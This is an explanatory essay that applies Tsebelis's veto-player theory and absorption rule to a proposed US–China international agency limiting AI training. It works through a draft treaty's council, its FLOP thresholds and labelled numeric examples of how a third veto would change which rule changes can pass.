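# The absorption rule and extra vetoes in a US–China AI agency

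## Why an AI agency might have more than two vetoes

When every member of a body holds a veto, the body can change its rules only if all of them agree. Whether another veto makes change harder depends on the new member's preferred policy, as the political scientist George Tsebelis showed in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000). Under the absorption rule, if that policy lies among those preferred by the existing veto holders, exactly the same changes can pass as before. Tsebelis calls such a veto "absorbed".

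The absorption rule is relevant to an international agency that would limit AI development and give the United States and China a veto each. No such agency exists yet. Other powers, such as Russia, India or the European Union, might also ask for a veto. Another veto could further limit how the agency can change its own rules, or it could be mostly symbolic.

### A council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have already written a complete draft treaty for one such agency, published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive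 tasks, until the world can do so safely. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

The states that join form a coalition with two organs. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, tracks chips, coordinates inspections and keeps the technical rules up to date. The Executive Council sits above it and begins with two members, the United States and China. The Council appoints the Director-General, adopts the budget and sets policy. It acts only by consensus, so a proposal fails if either member objects. Either member alone can also veto the Technical Body's decisions. A state outside the Council has much less influence. It can recommend an amendment, which the Council must consider but need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years.

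The technical rules are the most likely to need changing. The draft bans AI training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, known as floating-point operations (FLOP), and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It also requires states to move clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities if they have more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Other rules restrict research, such as work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. The Technical Body decides which of this research states must monitor and which they must prohibit.

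Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses, and they explain why even good guesses would become outdated. Historically, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had taken 2.7 × 10^25 at the start, so an unchanged limit would in effect be 27 times looser. The research restrictions should slow this trend, but Scher and colleagues allow that some progress may occur despite them, and they mention that the limit on unmonitored clusters might have to fall from 16 chips to 8. Companies and governments could also press for higher limits. Scher and colleagues count the difficulty of changing the rules as an advantage here, because a government under short-term pressure could not relax them without the other's consent.

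Ordinary technical changes start with a proposal from the Director-General, and either Council member can stop them. But if waiting would create a security risk, the draft lets the Director-General change the training thresholds, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research at once. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Suppose inspectors discover a much more efficient training method, and the Director-General lowers the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. Both powers must comply for thirty days, after which either can restore the old limit by withholding its approval.

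A third Council member would therefore gain a veto over every lasting change to these rules. It could also veto challenge inspections, the short-notice searches of suspect sites, because the Council must approve each one by consensus. It would not automatically gain a say over individual training runs. For runs that need approval, the draft requires written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site, naming the two countries rather than referring to Council members.

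### Who else might get a seat

Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may add other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development, but they don't say which, leaving membership to negotiation. In MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft, the Council consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China.

Demand for more Council seats is likely because the treaty works only if every capable state joins. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. They also accept that some states, including the permanent members of the UN Security Council, will join only on terms that suit their security and economic interests. A veto is one of the things the founders could offer, though a state that took it would also have to help pay the regular budget, which the draft funds only from Council members. But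 Scher and colleagues warn that the agreement is most responsive and flexible when few parties must consent to changing it. Once the treaty is in force, changing its governance structure requires an amendment, and amendments require consensus in the Council, so the United States and China would each appear able to block new vetoes.

The draft lets the Council involve other states without giving them a vote. The Council may hold deliberative sessions with states it chooses, which take part in the debate and receive the sensitive information they need for it. That might satisfy a government that mainly wants to be heard and kept informed, but it would do little for one that fears the two powers will agree on something without its consent.

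A council can also have more members without giving any of them a veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely matching text on the website of the 2025 book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It*, has a council of fifteen. The permanent members of the Security Council hold five seats, and the other ten rotate among elected states. Most decisions need only a majority. The draft also includes the thirty-day rule, but a majority of the members present and voting can make an emergency change permanent, even if the United States or China objects. Scher and colleagues instead give the two countries control because they think no AI agreement is viable without both.

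Other proposals concern leadership and membership more than blocking power. In May 2026, hours before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States and including China, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). A country could lead or belong to such a body with or without a veto. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led international forum that would set standards and share the technology with countries that follow the rules. His models for the forum included the International Atomic Energy Agency and the global rules on aviation safety, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

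China meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 states signed an agreement to establish in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders listed in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* include Russia and Brazil but not the United States. According to the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), its council will seek consensus and, if that fails, decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If all 29 voted, it would take ten states to block a decision, so not even China has a veto. In the most recent call, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. He asked for independent oversight, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI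 risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no voting rule. The draft by Scher and colleagues remains the one to work with, because it names the veto holders and gives a definite list of rules they could block.

### The vocabulary of vetoes

Tsebelis developed the theory to compare how easily national political systems can change policy. In Greece, a new law needs only parliament's agreement. In the United States, it needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the President, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the President. The theory's terms also apply to an international agency, and a small business can illustrate them.

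Ruth and Omar own a café that closes at 5 p.m. Their contract allows a new closing time only if both sign, so each is a *veto holder* (Tsebelis writes "veto player"). The 5 p.m. closing is the *status quo*, the rule that stays in force if they agree on nothing. Ruth would most like to close at 8 p.m. and Omar at 10 p.m., and these times are their *ideal points*. Assume that each prefers whichever closing time is nearer to their ideal. Ruth's ideal is three hours later than the present closing time, so she would prefer any time between 5 and 11 p.m. to the status quo. Omar's is five hours later, so he would prefer any time between 5 p.m. and 3 a.m. Both would therefore accept a change to any time between 5 and 11 p.m., and this range of changes that could pass is the *winset*.

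If the café already closes at 9, Ruth wants to move towards 8 and Omar towards 10, so any change makes one of them worse off and the winset is empty. The same is true of every closing time from 8 to 10. That range is the *unanimity core*, the set of policies that nobody can change without making some veto holder worse off. (Tsebelis calls it the Pareto set.) A 7 o'clock closing lies outside it, because both partners would gain by moving to 8.

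*Policy stability* is Tsebelis's term for how hard the status quo is to change. The smaller the winset, the higher the stability, and an empty winset means gridlock. Tsebelis points out that whether people like stability depends on whether they like the status quo. Someone who thinks 10^24 FLOP is the right limit will want an agency that can't easily change it, while someone who expects the limit to erode will want one that can.

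In the AI agency, the veto holders are governments, and a government's ideal point on the training ban is the FLOP limit it would choose by itself. When the Council settles several rules together, an ideal point becomes a position on a map, with the training limit on one axis and the cluster size on another, and closeness means distance on that map. Under the emergency power, the Director-General's new limit is in force for thirty days, but the old one returns if the Council does nothing. The old limit is therefore still the status quo that each government compares with a permanent change.

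The founders of such an agency would want to know whether to worry about how many vetoes they hand out or about who receives them. There is evidence that the number matters. For years the governments of what is now the European Union had to decide unanimously in their Council of Ministers, so each had a veto. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, introduced qualified majority voting. Tsebelis reports that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and that the single market was complete within five years. But the reform removed many vetoes at once, so it cannot show the effect of adding or removing a single veto.

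France is a closer comparison because the veto there stayed the same and only the politics around it changed. A French president can refuse to sign a government ordinance. Tsebelis argues that this power makes no difference when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. It mattered a great deal when President Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority. He refused to sign, and the government had to take the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws.

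The café works the same way. Suppose it still closes at 5 and a third partner joins with a veto. If the newcomer would choose 9, Ruth and Omar can still agree on any time between 5 and 11, but a newcomer who would choose 6 will veto anything later than 7.

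## What the absorption rule says and why it holds

A new café partner who would close at 9 p.m. won't block any change that Ruth and Omar both want, because 9 lies between the times they would choose themselves. Tsebelis's first absorption rule covered only veto holders who want the same thing. Several years later, he extended it to any veto holder whose ideal point lies among the others'.

### From counting chambers to comparing positions

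The absorption rule is a counting convention that treats two legislative chambers with the same political composition as one veto holder. Tsebelis (1995) named it in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, where he counted veto holders to compare how easily different constitutions allow policy to change. Simply counting the bodies whose consent a constitution requires would have given odd results. Italy's parliament, for example, has two chambers, but Tsebelis regarded the upper one as a duplicate of the lower, so a bill that suited one would suit the other.

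In Germany the number of veto holders changes with elections. Many federal laws need the approval of the Bundesrat, a second chamber in which the state governments vote, and most federal governments have been coalitions of two parties. Tsebelis counts two veto holders, the coalition parties, when the coalition controls both chambers, and three when the opposition controls the Bundesrat.

The 1995 article also contains two results about winsets that led to the later rule. First, adding a veto holder can never enlarge the winset, since any change that passes with the new veto holder would have passed without it. Second, if A and B both hold vetoes, the winset cannot grow when B's ideal point moves further from A's along the same straight line. A and the nearer B would have accepted any change that A and the more distant B would both accept.

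In 2000 Tsebelis placed three parties on a line, with party 2 between parties 1 and 3. If 1 and 3 already have vetoes, giving one to party 2 doesn't change the possible outcomes, and he called such a party a "mute" veto player. The same is true of any number of further parties between 1 and 3. His rule for any number of policy dimensions is that a veto holder is absorbed if its ideal point lies in the unanimity core of the others, even if it agrees with none of them.

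The French president's veto over ordinances shows how much absorption depends on who holds the office. In 1995 Tsebelis counted the president as having no veto. In 2000 he counted the veto over ordinances, but treated it as absorbed whenever the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. Mitterrand did not belong to the majority, so his veto was not absorbed. The right-wing government removed him as a veto holder by using ordinary laws instead of ordinances.

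The absorption rule was harder to apply to the United States. After the 1992 election the Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and Tsebelis at first counted the three as one veto holder, at least on some issues. He reported early signs that deadlock had ended. By 2000 he described their positions in those years as close but not identical, and he used the differences to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed while small changes later passed. Sharing a party was weak evidence that they shared an ideal point, and the same caution applies to an AI agency whose founders expect an ally of one power to vote as that power does.

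In *Veto Players*, the book that brought the theory together, Tsebelis (2002) describes the absorbed holder as one located "among" the others. A second chamber can then have a veto without affecting policy, and a coalition can add a party without changing what it enacts. Tsebelis warns that counting veto holders alone can mislead, because many may be absorbed, and he recommends comparing their positions.

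### The proof

The proof assumes that each veto holder prefers whichever policy is nearer to its ideal point, and that they all measure distance the same way. In the proof, Q is the status quo and X is a proposed change.

With a single issue, the midpoint between Q and X is the boundary between holders who prefer Q and those who prefer X. If the café closes at 5 and the proposal is 9, the midpoint is 7, and everyone whose ideal closing time is later than 7 is nearer to 9 than to 5. With two issues, policies are points on a map, and the boundary is the straight line through the midpoint at right angles to the line from Q to X. With three issues it is a flat plane, and mathematicians call the general version a *hyperplane*. In every case, holders whose ideal points are on X's side of the boundary prefer X.

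Now suppose that all the existing veto holders prefer X to Q. The argument has four steps.

1. All their ideal points lie on X's side of the boundary.
2. Their unanimity core lies there too. For two holders the core is the straight line between their ideal points, and for three it is the triangle with those points as corners. A flat boundary can't cut off part of such a shape without cutting off at least one corner, and every corner is the ideal point of a holder who prefers X.
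3. A newcomer whose ideal point is in the core is therefore also on X's side, and so prefers X.
4. Since X could be any change that the existing holders would all accept, the newcomer accepts every one of them. A new veto cannot make further changes possible, so the winset is exactly what it was.

Tsebelis argues in the opposite direction, by contradiction. He supposes that a newcomer in the core objects to some X that all the others prefer. The hyperplane would then separate the newcomer from all the others. But no point in the core can be separated this way, so the newcomer cannot have been in the core.

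The same result takes two lines of algebra. Let q and x be the positions of the status quo and the proposal, and v a holder's ideal point. The holder prefers x if its squared distance from v is smaller than that of q. Multiplying out both squares and cancelling the term they share leaves the condition

2v · (x − q) > |x|² − |q|²

The right-hand side is the same for every holder, while the left-hand side changes in proportion to v. An ideal point among the others is a weighted average of theirs, as 22.5 is the average of 22 and 23. Its left-hand side is therefore the same weighted average of their left-hand sides. If each of those exceeds the right-hand side, their average does too.

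If a newcomer is outside the core, its veto can block a change that would otherwise pass. Some flat boundary separates its ideal point from those of all the existing holders. If the status quo is on the newcomer's side of that boundary and the proposal is its mirror image on the other side, all the existing holders prefer the proposal but the newcomer prefers the status quo. Under the rule's assumptions, then, a veto is harmless at every status quo if and only if its holder is in the core.

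### Three vetoes over a training limit

The AI agency's limit on training runs is an example with a single issue. We can write the limit as an exponent of ten, so 24 stands for 10^24 FLOP and 23 for a limit ten times stricter. Measuring distance on this scale assumes that governments see a tenfold cut and a tenfold increase as equally large steps. All the positions below are invented for illustration.

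The status quo is 24. Power A would choose 23, one step away, so it prefers anything between 22 and 24 to the status quo. Power B would choose 22, two steps away, so it prefers anything between 20 and 24. The council can therefore pass any new limit between 22 and 24, which could make the limit up to almost a hundred times stricter.

A third veto holder at 22.5 prefers anything between 21 and 24 to the present limit. That covers the whole range on which A and B agree, so the third veto blocks nothing they would both accept. A holder at 23.5 also wants a stricter limit, but only slightly stricter, and will reject anything below 23, which halves the range. A holder at 24.5 wants to relax the limit while A and B want to tighten it, so no change can pass.

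A holder at 21 is outside the core, which runs from 22 to 23. It wants the limit tightened even more than B does, but its veto currently blocks nothing that A and B would agree to, because it would accept anything between 18 and 24. Suppose an alarming incident leads all three governments to cut the limit to 20, and their views later return to what they are now. A and B could then agree to raise the limit to anything up to 24, but the holder at 21 would accept nothing above 22, so its veto would halve the range of possible increases.

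| Third holder's ideal point | Changes that can pass from a limit of 24 | Changes that can pass from a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No third holder | Between 22 and 24 | Between 20 and 24 |
| 21 | Between 22 and 24 | Between 20 and 22 |
| 22.5 | Between 22 and 24 | Between 20 and 24 |
| 23.5 | Between 23 and 24 | Between 20 and 24 |
| 24.5 | None | Between 20 and 24 |

All these results follow from one feature of single-issue decisions. When every holder wants to move the limit in the same direction, the holder whose ideal point is nearest to the status quo decides how far it can go, and the range is twice that holder's distance from the status quo. With the status quo at 24, A is the nearest, one step away, so the range is two steps. The newcomer at 23.5 is half a step away, which cuts the range to one step. A newcomer between A and B can never be the nearest, because whichever side the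 status quo is on, either A or B is closer to it.

The core also shows which limits would become impossible to change. With two vetoes, only limits from 22 to 23 cannot be changed. A third holder at 21 extends the core down to 21. If the limit were 21.5, A and B would both want to raise it and, without the third holder, could agree on anything up to 22.5. The third holder would block any increase because it would want a lower limit. A third holder at 24.5 would instead extend the core up to 24.5, so the present limit of 24 could not be changed.

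Tsebelis gives several reasons why the width of the range matters, even though the council needs only one new limit. A wide range is more likely to contain a policy that also meets some outside requirement, and a narrow one rules out large changes. If changing a rule is itself burdensome, governments may not bother with a small improvement. In the example, the holder at 23.5 leaves room for a limit almost ten times stricter, so if inspectors discovered a training method that needed only a fiftieth of the computation, the council could not fully offset it.

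An absorbed veto doesn't change the range, but the council still has to pick a policy within it, and that choice depends partly on who can make proposals. Tsebelis calls whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer the *agenda setter*, who can choose the policy it likes best among those the others will accept. If A makes the offer, it proposes 23 and B agrees. If B makes the offer, it proposes just above 22, the strictest limit that A prefers to the status quo. The newcomer at 22.5 prefers either proposal to the status quo of 24, so its veto gives it no leverage if it can only accept or reject. If it could make the offer, it would get 22.5. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General proposes ordinary technical changes, and a third Council member would not gain that right. But the Council appoints the Director-General by consensus, so the newcomer could block a candidate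 whose proposals it expected to dislike.

### Absorbed and redundant vetoes

On today's decision the vetoes at 22.5 and 21 have the same effect, which is none. The holder at 22.5 is absorbed, so its veto would shrink the winset at no status quo whatever. The holder at 21 has a veto that is merely *redundant* on this decision, because it happens to agree with every change the other two would accept. (When Tsebelis writes of eliminating "redundant" veto players, he means absorbed ones.)

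A veto can also be redundant because someone else would block the change anyway. If the limit were 22.5, A would want to raise it and B would want to lower it, so no change could pass. A third holder at 24.5 could vote against every proposal without affecting any outcome. Its veto would begin to matter if the limit moved to 24, or if A joined B in wanting a stricter limit.

This makes a council's voting record a poor guide to how much a veto will restrict it. A member that has never blocked anything may be absorbed, or the council may not yet have faced a status quo at which that member's veto matters. An agency's founders must consider future limits as well as the present one, because a veto is hard to remove. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, changing the governance structure requires consensus in the Council, so a third member could veto the removal of its own veto.

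Absorption protects the winset when the status quo moves, but not when the governments' ideal points move, as they may after an election or a change of leader. The Bundesrat, Germany's second chamber, shows how quickly this can happen. *Institutions and Reform Policy* (Merkel 2003) examines the coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 1998. At first, states on the government's side had 35 of the Bundesrat's 69 votes, but that majority lasted only until February 1999. By April 2002, after a series of state elections, the government could rely on 16 votes and the opposition had 35. The other 18 belonged to states whose coalitions included parties from both sides. Those parties had agreed that their state would abstain whenever they could not settle on a position, and an abstention had the effect of a vote against.

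The Bundesrat's formal powers had not changed. They were also narrower than a count of vetoes would imply, because only about 55 per cent of legislation needed its approval, by Merkel's figures. Governments learned to split bills so that part of a reform could pass without the chamber's approval. A third veto in the AI agency would likewise matter only for the decisions it covered.

The positions of the two original powers matter as much as the newcomer's. Suppose A moves closer to B's view and now wants 22.2 instead of 23. The core shrinks to the stretch from 22 to 22.2, so the third holder, still at 22.5, is no longer absorbed. From a status quo of 24, A and B could now agree on anything between 20.4 and 24, but the third holder would reject anything below 21. Its veto now blocks outcomes that A and B would both accept, because they agree more than before. Even so, the council can now choose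 anything from 21 to 24, whereas before the range stopped at 22.

A newcomer's veto is easiest to absorb when the founders are far apart, but that is also when they have the least room for change. If one power wanted a limit of 25 and the other 21, the veto of any third country between them would be absorbed, but even without that veto the two powers could not change any limit between 21 and 25. So showing that a third veto would be harmless does not show that the agency would be flexible.

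### Why the number of vetoes is a poor measure of gridlock

If a council has ten veto holders spread evenly from 22 to 23 and starts with a limit of 24, it can agree on anything between 22 and 24, just as A and B could, because the eight in the middle are absorbed. A council with the same starting limit but only two veto holders, at 22 and 26, cannot agree on any change, although counting vetoes would suggest that it could change the limit more easily.

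Adding vetoes to a given council either shrinks the winset or leaves it unchanged, so the number of vetoes indicates the direction of the risk but not its size. Merkel argues that just counting veto players produces arbitrary results. One additional player that is internally united and far from the government can obstruct change more than a larger number of players who are close together. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, a paper on the European Union's voting rules, uses this shortcut when he writes that more veto players make the status quo harder to change, then corrects it in a footnote saying that some of them may have no impact.

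Changing the voting rule can free more policies than removing vetoes from the middle. If seven members stand in a line and each has a veto, every policy from the first member's ideal point to the seventh's is stuck, and removing the five vetoes in between would free none of them. Tsebelis (2018) shows that when five votes out of seven are enough, only policies between the third member's ideal point and the fifth's are stuck, because any proposal to move them in either direction meets at least three opponents.

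The number of veto players does have some predictive value across many countries. Tsebelis compared laws on working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies, and found that countries with one or few veto players passed significant laws more often than countries with many, particularly where the many held widely different positions. Countries with many veto players passed more laws in total because they passed more minor ones. A plausible reason why the count is predictive is that a government of five parties usually spans a wider range of views than a government of two, so across a large sample the number of parties can serve as a rough measure of the distance between them. The founders of an AI agency would be choosing one particular third member, so they could examine that government's position directly.

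## How much a third veto costs when several issues are decided

When two founding governments disagree about a single limit, a third can take any position between them and its veto will block nothing they both want. When the agency decides two issues together, the founders' ideal points are like two points on a map, and their unanimity core, the set of positions where a third veto is harmless, is only the straight line between them. If a newcomer's ideal point is even slightly off that line, then from some status quo its veto would block a change that both founders want.

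A third government can take a middle position on every issue and still not be absorbed. Suppose one founder is at (−1, −1) and the other at (1, 1), where the first number is the strictness of training limits and the second is the intrusiveness of inspections. A third government at (0.5, −0.5) is between them on both issues, but it is off the line that joins them because it leans towards one founder on training and the other on inspections. To be absorbed, it would have to lean towards the same founder by the same amount on both issues.

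This difficulty is greatest for an agency that starts with two vetoes. On two issues, three holders who do not stand in a line have a triangle as their core, and a fourth can fit inside it, as in the diagram Tsebelis uses to illustrate the rule. Each further issue raises the number of holders needed to enclose any space. On three issues, for example, the core of three holders is still a flat triangle, and a fourth would have to lie exactly on it to be absorbed. An agency with two founders and several rules to decide will therefore almost never find a third member that is exactly absorbed, though it may find one whose veto blocks very few changes that both founders would accept.

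### The cost of standing off the line

An invented example can show how large that loss is. Power A prefers the policy (−1, 0) and Power B prefers (1, 0), so B wants stricter training limits than A, and both want the same inspections. The status quo is (0, 2). Its training limits are halfway between what the two powers want, but its inspections are much more intrusive than either wants, perhaps because the rules were written just after an accident.

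Each power accepts any policy nearer to its ideal point than the status quo is. A is √5, or about 2.24, from the status quo, so the changes it would accept fill a circle of that radius around (−1, 0). B's circle is the same size, around (1, 0). The winset is the overlap of the two circles, a lens with its tips at (0, 2) and (0, −2). For two circles of equal radius r whose centres are a distance d apart, the area of the overlap is

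2r² arccos(d/2r) − (d/2)√(4r² − d²)

With r = √5 and d = 2, this comes to 11.07 − 4, or 7.07.

A third veto adds a third circle through the status quo, and only changes inside all three circles can pass. A newcomer at (0, 0) is on the line between A and B and is absorbed. Its circle has a radius of 2 and contains the whole lens, so the winset stays at 7.07. A newcomer at (0, −0.5) is off the line, but it wants even less intrusive inspections than A and B do, so its circle also contains the whole lens and its veto is redundant for this decision. Newcomers above the line, who want more intrusive inspections than A and B, shrink the winset.

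| Third holder's ideal point | Area of the winset | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| No third holder | 7.07 | – |
| (0, −0.5) | 7.07 | None |
| (0, 0) | 7.07 | None |
| (0, 0.25) | 6.62 | 6% |
| (0, 0.5) | 5.52 | 22% |
| (0, 1) | 2.79 | 61% |
| (0, 1.5) | 0.73 | 90% |

The areas for three circles come from dividing the winset into thin wedges starting at the status quo. Let q be the status quo, v a holder's ideal point and u a unit vector. The distance from q to the edge of the holder's circle in direction u is 2(v − q) · u. The edge of the winset is at the smallest of the three holders' distances. Integrating half the square of that smallest distance over every direction in which all three distances are positive gives the area.

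The loss grows faster than the newcomer's distance from the line. Doubling the distance from 0.25 to 0.5 more than triples the area removed from the winset, from 0.45 to 1.55. At 0.1 the newcomer would remove only about 1 per cent of the winset. Founders who fail to find an exactly absorbed partner therefore lose little by choosing one close to the line, provided the status quo is as far away as it is here.

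The loss depends on the newcomer's direction from the founders as well as its distance. A newcomer at (2, 0), one unit beyond B, would leave a winset of 5.82, a loss of 18 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for a newcomer one unit upwards, at (0, 1). The newcomer at (2, 0) agrees with the founders that inspections should be less intrusive and disagrees with them only about training limits. If it joined, B's veto would be absorbed, because B would stand on the line between A and the newcomer.

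If the status quo were a lamp and the line from A to B were a wall, a new veto holder on the wall or in its shadow would have no effect on the decision. The holder at (0, −0.5) is in the shadow when the status quo is at (0, 2). If the status quo moves to (0, −2), so that inspections are too weak for everybody, the shadow falls on the other side and the same holder shrinks the council's winset by 22 per cent. Only a position on the wall is harmless for every status quo.

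A new veto holder removes a larger share of the winset when the status quo is closer to the founders' ideal points. With a status quo of (0, 0.5), A and B can agree on few changes, and their winset has an area of only 0.16. A holder at (0, 0.25), which removed 6 per cent of the winset before, now removes about half. A holder at (0, 1) removes all of it, because the founders want less intrusive inspections than the present ones and this holder wants more intrusive ones. Its circle touches the founders' lens only at the status quo.

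That status quo is inside the triangle whose corners are the three ideal points, and no policy inside the triangle can change. With two vetoes, the only stuck policies were those on the line between A's and B's ideal points, which has no area. From anywhere else on the map, A and B could have found at least a small improvement. The newcomer at (0, 1) creates a triangle with an area of 1, and the founders would discover the problem only when the rules had drifted into it.

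Tsebelis draws American politics in much the same way, with the status quo inside a triangle formed by the House, the Senate and the President. In his diagram, the two chambers could make significant changes by themselves, but if each chamber had a single ideal point, the President's veto would rule out any change. Small changes may still pass because different majorities within a chamber can support different bills. A government that casts one vote in a council does not provide this extra room for change.

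Even patient members may never change a policy inside the triangle. In *Veto games*, Chen and Ordeshook (1998) modelled a committee whose members take turns making proposals for ever and can each veto any change. They found an equilibrium in which, if the status quo is outside the core, the first proposer offers a policy inside it and everyone accepts. A status quo already inside the core can last indefinitely. They also describe conditions under which members would rather alternate between several policies than keep one permanently, but an agency that alternately loosened and tightened its training limits would be hard to run.

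### Governments that care about different things

All the circles so far depend on each government caring equally about both issues. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out that much of Tsebelis's theory rests on assuming equal weights and no side payments. Without these assumptions, he argues, almost nothing general would follow from having many veto players, because players who cared about different issues could easily agree.

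Suppose the third holder is at (0, 0), midway between A and B, but gives training limits four times the weight of inspections. It multiplies the squared distance on training limits by four, then adds the squared distance on inspections. The status quo is again (0, 2), and somebody proposes (1, 0.5), which would bring much milder inspections and the training limits B wants.

The squared distance falls from 5 to 4.25 for A and from 5 to 0.25 for B, so both accept. A third holder with equal weights would also accept, because its squared distance would fall from 4 to 1.25. With the fourfold weight on training limits, the distance rises from 4 to 4.25, and the holder rejects the proposal. The current training limits already match its ideal, and the better inspections do not make up for losing them.

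The proof of the absorption rule requires a single flat boundary to separate those who prefer the proposal from those who prefer the status quo. A veto holder that weights the issues differently has a different boundary, so its position between the others doesn't determine how it will vote. The changes it would accept form an ellipse that is narrow in the direction of training limits, and its veto reduces the council's winset by 13 per cent, from 7.07 to 6.12. If only its position mattered, its veto would not reduce the winset.

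The absorption rule still holds when governments care more about one issue than another, as long as they all weight the issues the same way. If all three governments cared four times as much about training limits, stretching the map to twice its width would turn their ellipses back into circles, and the rule would hold on the stretched map. The rule can fail when governments weight the issues differently. A founder comparing possible third members would therefore have to consider both what each one wants and which issues it cares about most.

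Differences in salience can also create agreements. If the founders are again at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with a status quo of (0, 0), they can't agree on any change when both weight the issues equally. But if the first founder gives training limits four times the weight of inspections and the second does the reverse, both prefer (−0.5, 0.5) to the status quo, since the weighted squared distance falls from 5 to 3.25 for each. Each gives way on the issue it cares less about. A third holder at (0, 0) with equal weights would veto this bargain, because it already has what it wants. A government in the middle could therefore prevent the founders from trading, even though it looks like the safest choice for a third seat.

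Such trades are possible only if the council votes on packages. If a president can strike out part of a bill and sign the rest, the circle of outcomes the president would accept shrinks to a rectangle, with the president's ideal point at its centre and the status quo at one corner (Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga, 2009, *Veto players in presidential regimes*). In the example with a status quo of (0, 2), a veto holder at (0, 0) with this power would strike out every change to the training limits and accept only changes to inspections.

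If every member votes on each issue separately, the single-issue rule applies to each vote. The core for founders at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) would then be a square with their ideal points at opposite corners. Any newcomer inside the square would be absorbed, including the one at (0.5, −0.5), who was off the line between the founders. But the founders could no longer change any policy inside the square, even through a bargain that suited them both. A third veto would therefore block less additional change, mainly because the first two would already block more.

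### Finding out who the veto holders are and what they want

The positions of real governments are never known exactly, as they are in an invented example. Ganghof identifies three problems in applying the theory: determining who holds a veto, what each holder wants, and whether holders with the same preferences would behave alike. He warns that researchers who solve these problems case by case can almost always construct some explanation based on vetoes. His example is Giuliano Bonoli's study of pension reform. The British government, supposedly a single veto player, made concessions, and Bonoli explained them by splitting the executive into several players.

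A written treaty would name the members of an AI agency's council, but courts or other bodies might also be able to stop a decision. Tsebelis expected that judges would usually be absorbed, because the parties that appoint them choose people whose policy positions they know. Ganghof responds with the case of German tax law, where the parties and the Constitutional Court agreed that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. In practice, the parties preferred unequal taxes because of budgets, efficiency and elections. The Court looked for rules it could defend in law, and it became a crucial veto player. Similarly, founders who chose a third member because it shared their general aims could find that it disagreed with them about a particular threshold.

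The German case shows why it is hard to know what governments want. A government may support a policy only because it believes the policy will bring about an outcome it wants, such as growth or safety. Ganghof illustrates this with the tax cuts that followed the American reform of 1986. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger treated the reform as a shock that put similar pressure on all the rich democracies, and found that countries with more than one veto player cut their rates less. Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand made cuts comparable to Margaret Thatcher's in Britain. Tsebelis took this as a sign that governments without internal divisions can change policy a lot once they decide to.

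Ganghof argues that parties of the left cut taxes on the rich because finance ministers changed their minds about what high rates would do to their economies. If beliefs converged across countries, they should also have converged among the veto players within each country, and the number of players would then no longer have mattered. He reports evidence that this happened. Australia did not have just one veto player, because its Senate could have rejected the cuts. A serious AI accident might similarly bring governments' positions closer, and a map of those positions drawn before the accident would then overstate the cost of a third veto.

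Tsebelis addresses part of the measurement problem. He writes that a prediction requires knowing both the players' preferences and the status quo, and that partners may be close on one issue and far apart on another. Social democrats and Christian democrats might agree about pensions but not about religious schools. The status quo is sometimes easy to find, as when last year's budget continues automatically if parliament passes no new one. It is harder to find for a law on workers' safety, which may affect many earlier laws, so there he averages over all the positions the status quo could have. An AI agency's numerical limits would resemble the budget, because everyone would know the current threshold even if they had to guess what each government would prefer.

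Even two governments with the same ideal point may use their vetoes differently. In Tsebelis's theory, a player accepts even a small improvement if it outweighs the burden of making the change. Ganghof argues that an opposition party may refuse a small improvement because voters will credit the government. He expresses this as a *sacrifice ratio*, which is the greatest distance from its ideal point at which a player will accept a new policy, divided by the status quo's distance from that point. Tsebelis's player has a ratio of one, and a player who demands a substantial gain has a lower ratio.

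The sacrifice ratio matters even for a veto that is absorbed. In the single-issue example, with a training limit of 24, the third holder at 22.5 blocked nothing. The status quo is 1.5 steps from its ideal, so if its sacrifice ratio is 0.6, it accepts only new limits within 0.9 steps (0.6 × 1.5). It rejects anything above 23.4, and the council can no longer make small cuts that leave the limit between 23.4 and 24. A government whose public regards every deal with Washington or Beijing as a concession might behave like this. It might also hold out for a favour on some unrelated matter, which measuring distances on these issues would not reveal.

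Some players are more accommodating than their formal power suggests. In the Australian Senate, minor parties and independents have usually held the deciding votes since 1962. They have almost no chance of forming a government, so they gain little by making the government fail, and they are careful to avoid a reputation for obstruction. Ganghof concludes that it may be quite misleading to class the Senate with chambers that the main opposition party controls. He also suggests that small coalition parties may have a ratio above one, accepting minor policy losses because they benefit from being in a government that gets things done. A middle power that valued its seat beside the United States and China might do the same.

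### Does distance predict change better than number?

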